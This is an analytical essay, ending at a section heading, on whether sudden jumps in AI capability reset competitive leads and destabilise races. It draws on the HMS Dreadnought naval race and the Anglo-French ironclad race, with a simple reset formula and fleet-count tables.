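# Do sudden jumps in AI capability reset leads and make competition less stable?

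## What a sudden jump is and how it could change a lead

In December 1906 Britain's Royal Navy commissioned HMS Dreadnought, a battleship so much faster and more heavily gunned than its predecessors that it made every older battleship second-rate, including Britain's own. According to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-Online, contemporaries and later historians faulted Admiral Sir John Fisher, the navy's professional head, for wiping out his country's advantage. But Britain never lost its lead, and in 1914 it had 29 large warships of the new type to Germany's 17.

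A comparable jump could come in artificial intelligence. Researchers have long discussed an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems help to build better AI systems and progress speeds up with each round. Several competitors would feel the effects. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, counts two AI races under way at once, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. Writers who expect a sudden jump to make these contests more dangerous usually have one or more of four claims in mind:

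- Jumps reset leads. The new technology cuts the value of what competitors already own, and the advantage that rested on it shrinks or disappears.
- Jumps intensify racing, meaning that competitors speed up development because a rival might get there first.
- Jumps raise fear of attack, so that a state becomes readier to strike.
- Jumps lead to corner-cutting: competitors accept more risk of accident or harm in order to move faster.

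Any of these can be true while the others are false. Germany was already racing before 1906, because its Navy Bills of 1898 and 1900 had laid out a massive expansion aimed at Britain, according to 1914-1918-Online. A reset doesn't start a race if the follower lacks the money or shipyards to exploit it. A rich competitor can race without cutting corners by paying for more engineers and equipment. And two AI companies may both skimp on testing without fearing attack, because neither has an army.

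*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) similarly distinguishes three dangers: being overtaken by a rival, triggering a war, and humanity losing control of AI altogether. It connects the third to a "race to the bottom" on safety. Even if one of these dangers is low, the others may not be. For example, a country could be quite safe from being overtaken and still frighten its rival into a war.

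### Leads, jumps and attacks

A lead is how far one competitor, the leader, is ahead of another, the follower. Analysts can measure it in capability (what the best system can do), in stock (ships, warheads, or the chips that supply compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models) or in time (how many months the follower needs to get where the leader is now). A lead can shrink by one measure and not by another. Suppose the follower is six months behind and both competitors' AI improves by one unit of capability a month, so the gap is six units. If both speed up to three units a month, the gap is still six units, but the follower now needs only two months to get where the leader is now. Whether the lead has shrunk depends on whether time or capability decides the contest.

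A discontinuity, or sudden jump, is a single advance far beyond the earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of historical cases meant to inform expectations about AI, measures the size of a jump by how many years early the progress came. If an advance that would have taken 100 years at the old rate arrives after five, it is a 95-year discontinuity. AI has improved quickly for years, so even an impressive model is not a discontinuity if it only continues that trend.

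The trend also looks different to insiders and outsiders. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI firms that might agree to slow down together, and assumes that each firm sees the other's internal capabilities only after a delay. The longer the delay, the bigger the lead a firm can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it becomes to break the agreement. Steady progress inside a company can therefore look like a sudden jump to everyone else on the day of release, and rivals react to what they see.

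A reset is a fall in the value of existing stock that shrinks or removes the lead that stock gave. Leapfrogging occurs when the follower then passes the leader by adopting the new technology without first matching the leader in the old one. A reset only gives the follower a chance to leapfrog, and Germany had that chance in 1906 but did not succeed.

International relations scholars distinguish between preemptive and preventive attacks. A preemptive attack is a response to a threat that the attacker thinks is imminent, as when a government fires its missiles because it believes a rival is about to fire. A preventive attack is a response to a threat that the attacker expects to face later. A government might sabotage a rival's data centres this year because it expects the rival's AI to be unbeatable in three years, even though the rival has no current plan to attack. In theory at least, many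 preventive wars result from a commitment problem. The rising power would like to promise not to use its future strength, but nothing will hold it to that promise once it is strong, so the two sides fail to reach a bargain that would have suited both.

Either fear can be dangerous even if it is wrong. Rendall and colleagues note that worries about a first strike might make states quick to attack in a crisis even if those worries were unjustified. Patell and Guest (2026) argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* that the risk of extreme preventive action rises if adversaries of the United States think it can turn AI into overwhelming power, even if it never can.

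### Levelling jumps and one-sided jumps

The word "jump" covers two different events. A levelling jump makes the capabilities that competitors have already built less valuable. The competitor with the most of them loses the most, so the gap between rivals narrows. A one-sided jump widens the gap by giving one competitor a capability that nobody else has.

Much of the alarm about AI concerns jumps by one competitor alone. In the extreme case, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage, which Patell and Guest define as the ability to get its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. A small initial edge in building capable AI might compound into a much bigger one, particularly during takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Patell and Guest add that no one knows whether a decisive strategic advantage is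 possible. Against a nuclear-armed rival, the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below an unacceptable level, which would require meeting many demanding technical conditions.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) give another reason for doubt in *Against racing to AGI*. They write that advocates of racing seem to picture a level of capability at which AI dominates everything weaker, including AI just one level below. Development may be more continuous than that, with no single step conferring dominance. A leader would then have to be several levels ahead, which is hard to achieve while rivals are also advancing. They also raise the possibility that military strength will still depend mainly on large numbers of weapons such as drones, in which case having the most capable model would not decide much by itself. They accept, however, that large leads could still appear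 quickly if each system can devise better algorithms for the next and the returns do not soon diminish.

Levelling and one-sided jumps may well have opposite effects on stability. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each choose whether to race or pause. Under some conditions both race, even though they recognise that a mutual race will probably end in ruin, because each fears the other's first-mover advantage more. This outcome dominates when the two are nearly level, which suggests that a levelling jump moves competitors towards such a race and a one-sided jump moves them away from it. Fear of domination, however, should be highest after a one-sided jump and lower once the rivals are close.

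I think the literature supports the second half of that contrast less well than the first, because being close does not guarantee safety.

AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, as Rendall and colleagues point out, and tests of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments may compare the same two AI programmes, disagree about which is stronger, and go to war, each believing it has a good chance of winning.

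A jump can also favour one side at first and level the competition later. For a while in 1906 only Britain had a Dreadnought, but then others built their own. How an AI jump would develop depends on whether rivals copy the advance faster than the leader builds on it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of how controls built into chips might reassure rival states, describes a pessimistic case in which an early lead speeds up the development of still better AI, and laggards find it practically impossible to catch up for as long as the growth continues. By contrast, Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think that espionage could make any advantage short-lived.

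### The arithmetic of a reset

A simple formula shows how much a levelling jump takes from the leader. Let S1 and S2 be the old stocks of the leader and the follower, n1 and n2 the number of new units each has built since the jump, and d the fraction of a new unit's strength that an old unit still has. The ratio of their strengths is then

(d·S1 + n1) / (d·S2 + n2)

Suppose the leader has 40 old units and 4 new ones, and the follower has 8 old units and 3 new ones. The numbers of old units are close to the real figures for 1898, when Britain had 39 capital ships (the largest and most powerful warships) and Germany had 8, according to *The Race with No Finish Line* (Skold, 2023). The numbers of new units are invented.

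| Value old units keep (d) | Leader's strength | Follower's strength | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it (1) | 44 | 11 | 4.0 | 33 |
| A quarter (0.25) | 14 | 5 | 2.8 | 9 |
| None (0) | 4 | 3 | 1.33 | 1 |

The same ships and shipyards give a fourfold lead or a lead of a third, depending only on how much the old ships are worth. In the bottom row, the old ships count for nothing and the ratio is 4 to 3. After a full reset, the lead depends on the rate of production. The National Interest's article *Dreadnought* describes a similar change in Britain's position, from a lead of 25 first-class battleships to a lead of one ship in the newest class.

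Even without a jump, the old lead would slowly shrink as both sides kept building. If the leader builds 4 units a year and the follower 3, and old units keep their full value, the ratio takes twelve years to fall to 2. A full reset brings it below 2 in the first year.

A reset does not always help the follower. The ratio after a jump is a weighted average of the old ratio of stocks (here 5) and the ratio of new production (here 1.33), and a lower d, the share of their value that old units keep, puts more weight on production. A leader that outbuilds its rival by ten to one would therefore have a larger ratio after a full reset than before it. To overtake the leader, the follower has to outbuild it by more than d times the old gap. With a gap of 32 units, that means more than 8 extra units if old ones keep a quarter of their value, and a single extra unit if they keep none. This is why building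 programmes were important after 1906. Germany's was three large ships a year under the 1906 bill and four under the 1908 bill, according to 1914-1918-Online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015).

A jump's effect on a lead also depends on when the lead is measured. If the old units no longer count, and the leader has one new unit while the follower has none, the leader's advantage as a ratio is briefly unlimited. Skold, who calls the events of 1906 a "reset", finds that Britain's position got a temporary boost of this kind before the ratio fell.

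Applying the formula to AI requires care, first about what counts as old stock. A much better model may make last year's models nearly worthless, so d is close to zero for models. But algorithmic progress, meaning gains from better methods with compute held fixed, can usually run on chips that are already installed, and may make them more valuable. A jump of that kind could erase a lead in models but leave a lead in compute intact, or even enlarge it once the company with the most chips has learned the method. If military strength depends on the number of drones, most of the old stock survives there too.

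The formula also treats new production as independent of the old lead. That was roughly true of shipyards in 1906, since an obsolete battleship does not help to build a modern one, but AI systems do help to build their successors. If the leader's existing AI raises its rate of production, the old lead still affects the result through n1, even if the old models are worthless as products.

### What could count as evidence

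Nobody has yet observed a jump in AI large enough to test all four claims, so the evidence has to come from several sources, each with a weakness. Naval and nuclear history includes real jumps between armed rivals, but only a few, and other events at the time make their effects hard to isolate. Britain and Germany went to war eight years after the Dreadnought, for example, but Skold draws no direct connection between the naval race and the outbreak of the war. Statistical studies cover more cases in less detail, and the choice of cases can bias them. AI Impacts deliberately picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so it offers its rates only as a loose upper bound.

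Formal models make the reasoning exact. They can show that near-parity would produce a race under stated assumptions about what each side wants and knows, but not that governments or companies meet those assumptions. Theories of preventive war have the same difficulty, and Patell and Guest say that authors who apply them to AI differ dramatically in their estimates of how likely preventive conflict is. In experiments and simulation games, researchers can observe how people act in such a situation, but the participants have little at stake.

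The record of AI companies since 2023 is the most direct evidence on leads and safety practice. But it offers almost no evidence about war, and the models' effects are hard to isolate because money, talent and regulation were changing at the same time. Forecasts of sudden progress address the jump itself, but they depend on assumptions about how fast AI will improve AI, which is the question in dispute.

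## HMS Dreadnought and the Anglo-German naval race

A typical battleship of 1900 carried four 12-inch guns and various smaller ones, and its piston engines drove it at fifteen to eighteen knots. HMS Dreadnought carried ten 12-inch guns and could fire eight of them to one side, compared with four on older ships, according to 1914-1918-online. The designers left out medium-sized guns, which made the big ones easier to aim. Gunners corrected their range by watching where their shells splashed, and when guns of several sizes fired at once, they could hardly tell which gun had made which splash.

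The Dreadnought was the first battleship with steam turbines, which let it sustain almost 21 knots. Older battleships had piston engines that were liable to break down after long spells at full speed, so Skold puts their practical maximum at 14 knots. A faster ship can choose the range at which it fights, and it can catch an enemy or escape. An older battleship that met the Dreadnought would therefore face twice as many heavy guns at a range the Dreadnought chose. Older battleships could still fight each other, which became important later, when politicians had to decide which ships to count.

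Britain also built the ship very fast. Skold dates the start of construction to October 1905, fourteen months before the navy commissioned the ship. 1914-1918-online gives February 1906, which is when Skold says the ship was christened. According to Ross, in *HMS Dreadnought (1906)*, a large warship normally took two years to build. The builders saved time by using guns and turrets intended for other ships. The official price was £1.68 million, about £180,000 more than an older battleship. Sir William White, a former chief designer of the navy, thought the true cost was much higher, because the Admiralty (the department that ran the navy) must have ordered many parts under earlier budgets.

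### How much of Britain's lead disappeared

Historians describe *Dreadnought*'s effect on Britain's lead in opposite ways. Sondhaus writes in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910* that the new ship eliminated Britain's advantage and gave Germany an opportunity. Skold thinks it ruined the plans of Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, Germany's naval secretary, who nearly resigned. Both views are partly right. The new ship made more British ships than German ones obsolete, but Germany had to stop its building programme, copy a design it had not expected and find the money for it.

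By Skold's count, Britain had 39 capital ships in 1898, or 487.5% of Germany's 8, but by 1914 the figure had fallen to 147.6%. He takes his numbers from *The Statesman's Yearbook*, an almanac, and for each year counts only ships that ranked as first-rate that year. He counts battleships and battlecruisers (ships with battleship guns but thinner armour and higher speed) equally. He also made two broader counts, which include older and smaller ships.

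| Ships counted | British total as % of German total, before the race | Average, 1899–1915 | Average, later years only |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-rate capital ships | 343.9% (1885–1898) | 409% | 165.75% (1906–1915) |
| All large warships fit for combat | 274% (1875–1898) | 331% | 177% (from 1904) |
| All vessels | 211.6% (1875–1898) | 203.5% | not given |

The counting rule produces part of the apparent reset in the top row. A ship that loses its first-rate rank drops out of the count completely, which is the same as assuming in the reset formula that old units keep none of their value. The ratio therefore shows how far Britain's lead fell if only the newest ships mattered, but it can't show whether the older ones had become worthless.

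The timing also suggests that the Dreadnought did not cause most of the rise in the ratio. Skold says that Britain's temporary boost from having the new type first largely explains the high average of 409% for 1899–1915. But the average for 1906–1915 is only 165.75%, so if both figures are simple yearly averages, the ratio must have averaged about 757% between 1899 and 1905, before the Dreadnought entered service. An earlier change in the rankings is a likelier cause, since Skold notes that the more advanced battleships Tirpitz began building in 1898 also changed which ships counted as first-rate.

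The ratio for all large warships peaked at 628% in 1902 and averaged 177% from 1904, so a large part of its fall also came before the Dreadnought. Germany was already expanding its fleet, and Admiral Fisher, in office from October 1904, took many obsolete ships out of service to save money and crews. Both changes would have lowered the ratio even without a new type of battleship.

Counting only the new types of ship, Britain's lead was smaller than in 1898 but fairly steady. Britain had 29 to Germany's 17 at the outbreak of war, a ratio of 171%. At the Battle of Jutland in May 1916, the British fleet had 37 and the German fleet 21, a ratio of 176%.

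Whether each navy had met its own target depends on the count used. By 1910 the British government was unofficially aiming for a fleet 60% stronger than Germany's. Tirpitz wanted at least two-thirds of British strength, which naval strategists then commonly thought enough for an even chance in battle. By Skold's ratio for 1914, Germany had reached Tirpitz's target and Britain had missed its own, but the count of 29 to 17 reverses both results. The war supported the more favourable view of Britain's position, since the German fleet spent it confined to port and could do nothing about the British blockade.

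Britain kept its lead mainly because it could build more cheaply and quickly. German yards needed 42 months for a ship, or 35 in a crash programme. A ship of the new type cost Germany about £350,000 more than its predecessor, nearly twice the extra cost in Britain. Germany also had to widen the Kiel Canal, which links the Baltic to the North Sea, because the new ships did not fit through it. Skold concludes that Tirpitz could at best hope to build two ships for every three Britain built.

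Britain then raised the standard again with the Orion class, built from 1909 with 13.5-inch guns. German battleships did not match the Orions' weight of fire before the war. The naval historian Matthew Seligmann writes that Tirpitz had wanted a race in numbers alone, but the Royal Navy competed in both numbers and quality. A leader with better shipyards can gain from making its own fleet obsolete if it can also pay for the replacements.

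### Why Britain built the ship

If Britain built the Dreadnought to beat Germany, the jump in capability was part of a race already under way. Britain may instead have built it for other reasons and intensified the race by accident.

Arthur Marder, whose five-volume history of the Fisher years appeared between 1961 and 1970, argued that Fisher modernised the fleet to contain Germany. Later historians, whose work Ross reviews, offered other explanations. Jon Sumida argued in 1989 that Britain could no longer afford every kind of warship its interests required, which pushed Fisher to look for savings in new technology. Charles Fairbanks added in 1991 that a single size of gun saved money on ammunition and improved gunnery. He saw the Dreadnought as a by-product of the ship Fisher really wanted, the battlecruiser, which could protect British trade against French raiders.

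Nicholas Lambert went furthest, arguing that Fisher meant to defend the British coast with submarines and torpedo boats, a scheme known as flotilla defence, and to send squadrons of fast battlecruisers wherever the empire needed them. Under this plan, battleships would have become largely unnecessary.

The 1905–06 budget gives this revisionist view some support, because it provided for one battleship and four armoured cruisers of the type later called battlecruisers (the government later dropped one of the four). Ross himself suggests that Fisher used the Dreadnought to demonstrate turbines and uniform heavy guns, and then defeated his own purpose by building it so quickly. The first battlecruiser was ready for trials only in the autumn of 1908, two years after the Dreadnought. The navy had to order ships in the meantime, and a committee that Fisher had set up recommended more battleships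 of the Dreadnought type, since Japan had just defeated Russia and the main remaining threat, Germany, was building battleships.

In *Naval History by Conspiracy Theory*, Seligmann attacks the revisionists' use of evidence. The revisionists argue that the Admiralty destroyed the papers describing Fisher's real plans, and that the surviving war plans, which rely on battleships, were a smokescreen. About 98% of the Admiralty's registered files have vanished, but the indexes survive, so historians can check whether a file they believe once existed is listed. Fisher also stationed a new Home Fleet, made up mainly of the newest battleships, at the only properly defended harbour facing the North Sea, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to guard those waters with torpedo craft.

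The revisionists also hold that France and Russia worried the Admiralty more than Germany did until about 1906. Seligmann tests this claim in *The Franco-Russian Naval Threat in British Naval Thinking, 1899-1906* and finds that British naval intelligence had a low opinion of both fleets. In 1900 its director, Reginald Custance, judged the Russian navy incapable of a prolonged struggle at sea. British attachés reported that French building plans changed with almost every minister. The Admiralty was therefore free to think about Germany well before the Dreadnought.

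Seligmann is more convincing about what the navy did. By August 1914 it had ordered 32 dreadnought battleships, and Seligmann points out that it stationed all of them facing Germany. Fisher's private intentions in 1904 are harder to establish. Skold accepts the revisionist point that Fisher wanted to transform the navy for reasons of his own, but holds that Germany was among his top priorities.

### Would other navies have built it anyway?

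Another historian, John Brooks, thinks the ship was a mistake. The Admiralty had traditionally let other navies innovate and then outbuilt them, as when it answered the French ironclad La Gloire with HMS Warrior. Brooks argues that Fisher's radical design forced Germany to respond, and that another modest improvement on the old type would have delayed the race without endangering Britain. The new ship also carried technical risks, at a time when Britain's strategic position was strong and improving.

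Ross objects that Brooks hardly considers the battlecruisers. Ross writes that once Britain had ordered them, there was no point in building more slow battleships with only a few heavy guns.

How long Britain could safely have waited to build the Dreadnought depends on how close its rivals were to building a similar ship. In 1903 the Italian designer Vittorio Cuniberti published plans for a battleship with twelve 12-inch guns, and an American naval officer, Homer Poundstone, proposed one with twelve 11-inch guns. British leaders also learned of American, Italian and Japanese plans to build such ships, but none was close to completion. The United States began its first two in December 1906 and finished them in early 1910. German designers did not consider a ship with more than four 11-inch guns until they heard about the Dreadnought.

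The new type would therefore probably have appeared by about 1910 without Fisher, who brought it forward by roughly three years. Britain's older battleships would have lost much of their value fairly soon anyway. Moving first let Britain choose the date and get the first ship, but waiting might have given it several more years of use from a fleet that Germany could not match.

### The race speeds up, after a delay

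The German naval law of 1898 provided for 19 new battleships, and the law of 1900 raised the total to 38. After Britain began building Dreadnought, a law of 1906 added six large cruisers and allowed bigger battleships. The law of 1908 cut the service life of a battleship from 25 years to 20 and raised the planned fleet to 58 capital ships. The naval budget rose from £13.9 million to £17 million in a single year, whereas earlier annual increases had usually been about £1 million. A fifth law followed in 1912.

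Germany's naval expansion was partly a response to the Dreadnought, since the extra money in 1908 allowed Germany to build the more expensive type of ship. But Tirpitz had long wanted a fleet of sixty capital ships. Sondhaus explains that Tirpitz presented his programme in stages because asking for everything at once would have offended the German parliament and provoked a crisis with Britain. He would probably have asked for further naval laws whatever Britain had built.

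Britain at first slowed its naval building. The figures below, from Sondhaus and Skold, give the number of capital ships in each year's programme.

| Budget year | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| 1905–06 | 4 | 3 |
| 1906–07 | 3 | 3 |
| 1907–08 | 3 | 3 |
| 1908–09 | 2 | 4 |
| 1909–10 | 8 | 4 |
| 1910–11 | 5 | 4 |

The Liberals won the election of January 1906, and many of them had campaigned to spend less on arms and more on social programmes. Britain's head start made cuts look safe. When the Admiralty planned its small programme for 1908–09, Britain had built or was building nine of the new ships, and Germany was building four. British naval spending fell from a peak of £36.9 million in 1904 to £34.3 million in 1907–08, then rose to £51.6 million by 1914.

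The naval scare of 1909 was the turning point. British intelligence reported that Germany was collecting materials and placing contracts ahead of schedule. In January the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the German ambassador that Germany might have 13 new capital ships by 1912, or even 17 or 21 if it used its full shipbuilding capacity. The Admiralty asked for six ships and then for eight, while David Lloyd George and Winston Churchill, who wanted money for social reform, insisted on four. The cabinet agreed on four at once and four more if German shipbuilding made them necessary. Conservatives campaigned under the slogan "we want eight, and we won't wait", and in July Parliament approved the other four.

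The feared acceleration in German shipbuilding barely happened. Sondhaus finds from construction start dates that German yards began only one ship early, the Oldenburg, and only by a month. Tirpitz told a German parliamentary committee in March that Germany would have 13 ships by late 1912, but by then few in Britain were inclined to believe him. Marder and another naval historian, Peter Padfield, thought he was trying to speed up construction. Skold calls the early contracts a technical violation of the naval laws. The contracts were a reasonable cause for suspicion, even though the ships did not arrive early.

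The reset made this mistake much more alarming. In February 1909 Britain had 12 dreadnoughts built or under construction, so it needed six more to stay ahead of the 17 German ships forecast. An error of four ships would have mattered far less with the lead Britain had in 1898. The alarm also depended on ignoring older ships. Many in Britain held that "only dreadnoughts count", but later that year Tirpitz noted that Britain had enough older battleships to match the next two navies combined, even under a limit he was proposing.

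Secrecy made the problem worse. In March 1909 Grey proposed that each country let the other's naval attachés inspect its shipyards, which would have settled the dispute over ship numbers. Germany refused because, according to Sondhaus, Tirpitz was willing to reveal how many ships he was building but wanted to hide the size and quality of his latest designs.

The scare had other causes besides the Dreadnought. The opposition used the navy to attack the government's social spending. British shipyards were short of work, and one minister estimated that a single battleship kept some 7,000 men fully employed for two years. German law also guaranteed money for ships years ahead, while the British Parliament voted it annually, so British ministers could not be sure of funds to catch up later. But the jump in 1906 had created the small, uncertain margin that both countries were now arguing over.

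Britain's eight ships had the effect the Admiralty wanted. By May 1909 Tirpitz had all but admitted in private that Germany had lost the race, though he kept building. Two years of talks failed, largely because Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war as well as a limit on ships. Skold dates Germany's retreat from the race to 1912.

### The fear of another Copenhagen

In 1807 the Royal Navy attacked Copenhagen, the capital of neutral Denmark, and seized the Danish fleet to keep France from taking it. A century later many Germans feared that British battleships would appear without warning and destroy the German fleet in harbour. Seligmann describes this "Copenhagen complex" as a regular theme of German popular culture. British readers also feared a surprise German invasion, and novels such as Erskine Childers's *The Riddle of the Sands* (1903) encouraged that fear.

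Years before the Dreadnought, Tirpitz's strategy assumed that Britain might launch a preventive attack. Until his fleet reached two-thirds of British strength, Germany would be in what he called a danger zone, in which Britain might strike while it could still win easily.

The first alarm was the most serious. Late in 1904, soon after taking office, Fisher reportedly suggested to King Edward VII that Britain seize the German fleet at Kiel, and the king told him he must be mad. Lord Selborne, the minister in charge of the navy, believed Fisher meant it. Several British newspapers urged an attack on the fleet. Kaiser Wilhelm II ordered discreet preparations to meet a British strike in the spring, and his military staffs drew up a plan to close the entrance to the Baltic by occupying part of Denmark. In February 1905 Arthur Lee, a junior navy minister, said the navy would strike before the other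 side had time to read in the newspapers that war had begun, and the kaiser summoned the British ambassador to complain.

All this happened at least eight months before work on the Dreadnought began. Fisher may only have wanted to frighten Berlin, since the Admiralty's records contain no study of such an attack. Skold takes him more seriously, writing that Fisher came into office prepared to take preventive action if necessary and repeated the idea at the height of the crisis over Morocco in 1905–06.

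After 1906, the German chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, still worried that Britain might start a preventive war to stop German shipbuilding. But no later scare was clearly worse than that of 1904–05, so there is little sign that the jump to Dreadnought increased German fear of a British strike. Germans feared a strike because Britain was far stronger at sea, and a jump that levelled the two navies should, if anything, have reduced that fear.

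The Dreadnought may nevertheless have made the danger last longer. Skold describes the danger zone as "ever-widening". Whenever Britain improved its ships, Germany had to wait longer for safety. Germany also had to wait for the Kiel Canal to be ready for its big ships. Fisher expected this to happen in October 1914 and predicted that war would follow immediately. The canal opened in June and war came in August. His prediction was close, but that is weak evidence that naval calculations set the date, because the crisis that led to war began with an assassination in the Balkans.

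### The battlecruisers lost at Jutland

Three British battlecruisers, Indefatigable, Queen Mary and Invincible, blew up at Jutland on 31 May 1916, killing more than 3,000 men. The losses seem to fit the claim that jumps lead to corner-cutting, because Fisher had given up armour for speed. Invincible carried eight 12-inch guns and could reach 26 knots, five knots faster than Dreadnought, but had thinner armour.

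Fisher intended the battlecruiser to stay out of the enemy's effective range and hit from a distance, so, as Ross puts it, the ship could not be effective without an accurate long-range gun. For that accuracy, Fisher was relying on a mechanical calculator that the inventor Arthur Pollen was still developing when Britain ordered the ships. The navy took a large technical risk. Skold reports Sumida's conclusion that it had all the right technology except for the control of its gunfire.

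Lambert disputes that the design was at fault. He argues that the only problem with the ships may have been that crews kept large amounts of propellant, the explosive charge that drives the shell out of the gun, in the turrets so that they could fire faster. Crews normally store propellant in a protected magazine deep in the hull and send it up in small quantities. If charges are left in the turret and the doors below are open, a single hit can set off a flash that reaches the magazine and destroys the ship. Skold finds the argument very plausible. Robert Massie, another historian of the naval war, thinks that poor gunnery training and signalling contributed as much as bad tactics and thin armour.

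Neither explanation strongly supports the corner-cutting claim. Thin armour, if that was the cause, was Fisher's choice in 1905, when Britain was well ahead and no rival had a comparable ship. He wanted speed for tactical reasons and was under pressure to save money. If ammunition handling was the cause, crews did accept more risk of an explosion to shoot faster, but they did so under the pressure of war, a decade after the jump.

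The building of the Dreadnought is a better example of haste. Fisher put untried engines into a battleship and completed it in little over half the normal time. The government drew up its 1906–07 programme before the navy had tested either the Dreadnought or a battlecruiser, though it put off the detailed shipbuilding vote, hoping to learn from trials. The new engines worked well. In Ross's view, the main drawback of the hurry was that Britain committed itself to a type of ship Fisher had hoped to replace.

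### How far the race contributed to war in 1914

By 1914 the naval race had become much less intense. Skold sees no direct link between the race and the outbreak of war, but argues that it contributed indirectly by turning Britain against Germany and tying it more closely to France. British and French officers discussed how to fight Germany together. France moved its fleet to the Mediterranean and Britain concentrated its own in the North Sea, which left Britain with what Henry Kissinger called "moral obligations" to defend the French coast. Britain had previously planned to match the navies of any two powers, but the scare of 1909 led it to measure its navy against Germany's alone.

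The historians Zara Steiner and Keith Neilson doubt that the naval race was necessary to bring Britain into the war. They argue that a neutral Britain would have faced either a Europe under German control or a victorious France and Russia that no longer trusted it, so it might have joined the war anyway. Paul Kennedy, a historian of Anglo-German rivalry, replies that the only side British ministers considered joining in July 1914 was that of France and Russia against Germany, partly because of the naval race. Skold accepts both points, which is reasonable because the race made Britain's choice of enemy clearer even if it did not make war inevitable.

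The Dreadnought itself contributed less to Anglo-German hostility than the naval race as a whole. Britain settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904, and serious discussion of sending British troops to Belgium began as early as 1905, both before the ship was launched.

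## Ironclad warships, where the weaker navy moved first

Half a century before HMS Dreadnought, France tried to overcome British naval superiority by making strength at sea depend on a new kind of ship. Henri-Joseph Paixhans, a French artillery officer, had argued in 1822 that Britain would win as long as that strength depended on numbers, so France should build small steamships with a few large guns firing explosive shells. The ships would also need iron armour, because the British would copy the guns. According to *The Great Race* (Breemer, 2011), Paixhans thought the change would help France even after Britain copied the guns, since the new ships needed fewer experienced sailors and Britain had far more of those than France.

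In March 1858 France began building La Gloire, the first seagoing warship with iron armour. Its emperor, Napoleon III, wanted British support for redrawing the borders of Europe. Andrew Lambert, in *Politics, Technology and Policy-Making, 1859-1865*, argues that Napoleon built an armoured fleet to put pressure on Britain and had no intention of invading. (He is not the Nicholas Lambert who wrote about Fisher.)

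### Why wooden battleships lost their value

A solid cannonball usually made a hole in an oak hull that the crew could often plug, but a shell exploded inside the hull and set it on fire. France adopted shell guns across its fleet in 1837, and Britain followed in 1839. In November 1853 a Russian squadron used shell guns to destroy a Turkish one at Sinope, on the Black Sea, with almost no loss to itself.

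Armour could protect ships from shells. In October 1855, during the Crimean War, three French floating batteries (slow gun platforms covered with four inches of wrought iron) helped bombard a Russian fort at Kinburn. Shells hit them many times but did no serious damage. A British officer, Colonel Claremont, later watched French gunners fire at iron plates from twenty metres. Hollow shot turned to dust, solid shot broke up, and cast-steel shot split the plates but did not go through. A wooden battleship could therefore neither withstand shells nor do much harm to an armoured opponent.

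La Gloire entered service in August 1860. Its designer, Henri Dupuy de Lôme, had covered its wooden hull from end to end with about 4½ inches of iron and given it a steam engine and 36 guns. He promised that one such ship among a wooden fleet would be like a lion among sheep. Lambert thinks the French really intended such ships for attacking dockyards. Forts had long kept wooden ships away from Portsmouth and the other British naval bases, but an armoured steamship could come close and stay until it had silenced the forts' guns.

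Britain could have moved first. Its navy had a design for an armoured frigate ready in March 1858, the month France ordered La Gloire, but Sir Baldwin Walker, who was responsible for ship design, saw no advantage in moving first. He wrote that a country with so large a navy should not introduce a costly new class of ship until a foreign power forced it to, which he now thought France had done.

The Admiralty ordered HMS Warrior in May 1859 and launched it in December 1860. Warrior had an iron hull and displaced about 9,100 tons, compared with La Gloire's 5,500. It was also slightly faster, so its captain could choose the range. Its armour covered only 56% of the hull, and the prime minister, Lord Palmerston, at first thought the unarmoured bow and stern made it inferior to the French ship.

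### How long France was ahead

The table counts seagoing ironclads in service at the end of each year, using the completion dates Lambert lists. It leaves out floating batteries, coastal turret ships and the smallest ironclads of both navies.

| End of year | France | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1860 | 1 | 0 |
| 1861 | 1 | 1 |
| 1862 | 6 | 4 |
| 1863 | 6 | 5 |
| 1864 | 6 | 8 |
| 1865 | 11 | 9 |
| 1866 | 12 | 14 |
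| 1867 | 16 | 17 |
| 1868 | 16 | 22 |

France had the only seagoing ironclad for fourteen months, until Britain completed Warrior in October 1861. From January 1862, France had more than Britain for another two years. Britain moved ahead in February 1864, fell behind again in May 1865 when a batch of delayed French ships entered service, and took the lead for good in September 1866. StrategyPage's *The Great Anglo-French Ironclad Race, 1858-1870* gives Britain a much larger lead of eleven to five in 1864, probably because it includes smaller vessels. I trust it less because it lists a British ironclad in commission in 1860, before Warrior was finished.

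Lambert dates Britain's undisputed superiority to 1864 because of the quality of its ships, as the date is hard to justify by numbers alone. British armour plate was at least 25% stronger than French, and the biggest British ships had no French equal. Warshipsresearch's *strength of french navy in 1865 as seen* (2011) reprints a survey of the two fleets by Robert Main, a writer of the time. He also thought the best British ships were clearly better and the French "hardly inferior" in numbers.

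How much of its old lead Britain lost depends on how much a wooden battleship was still worth. In April 1861 the shipowner and MP William Lindsay told the House of Commons that Britain had 53 wooden steam battleships complete and France 35, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. When those fleets are counted along with the ironclads in service at the end of 1862, the reset formula puts France ahead only if a wooden battleship had less than a ninth of an ironclad's strength. It may well have had less in a battle between fleets. But it was often the better ship for war in distant seas, because the seaworthiness of early ironclads was doubtful, those with iron hulls quickly collected weed and barnacles, and those with wooden hulls rotted behind their armour. France could give up the old type because it needed few battleships outside Europe, while Britain had to keep its wooden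 fleet and build a new one as well.

### Why Britain caught up

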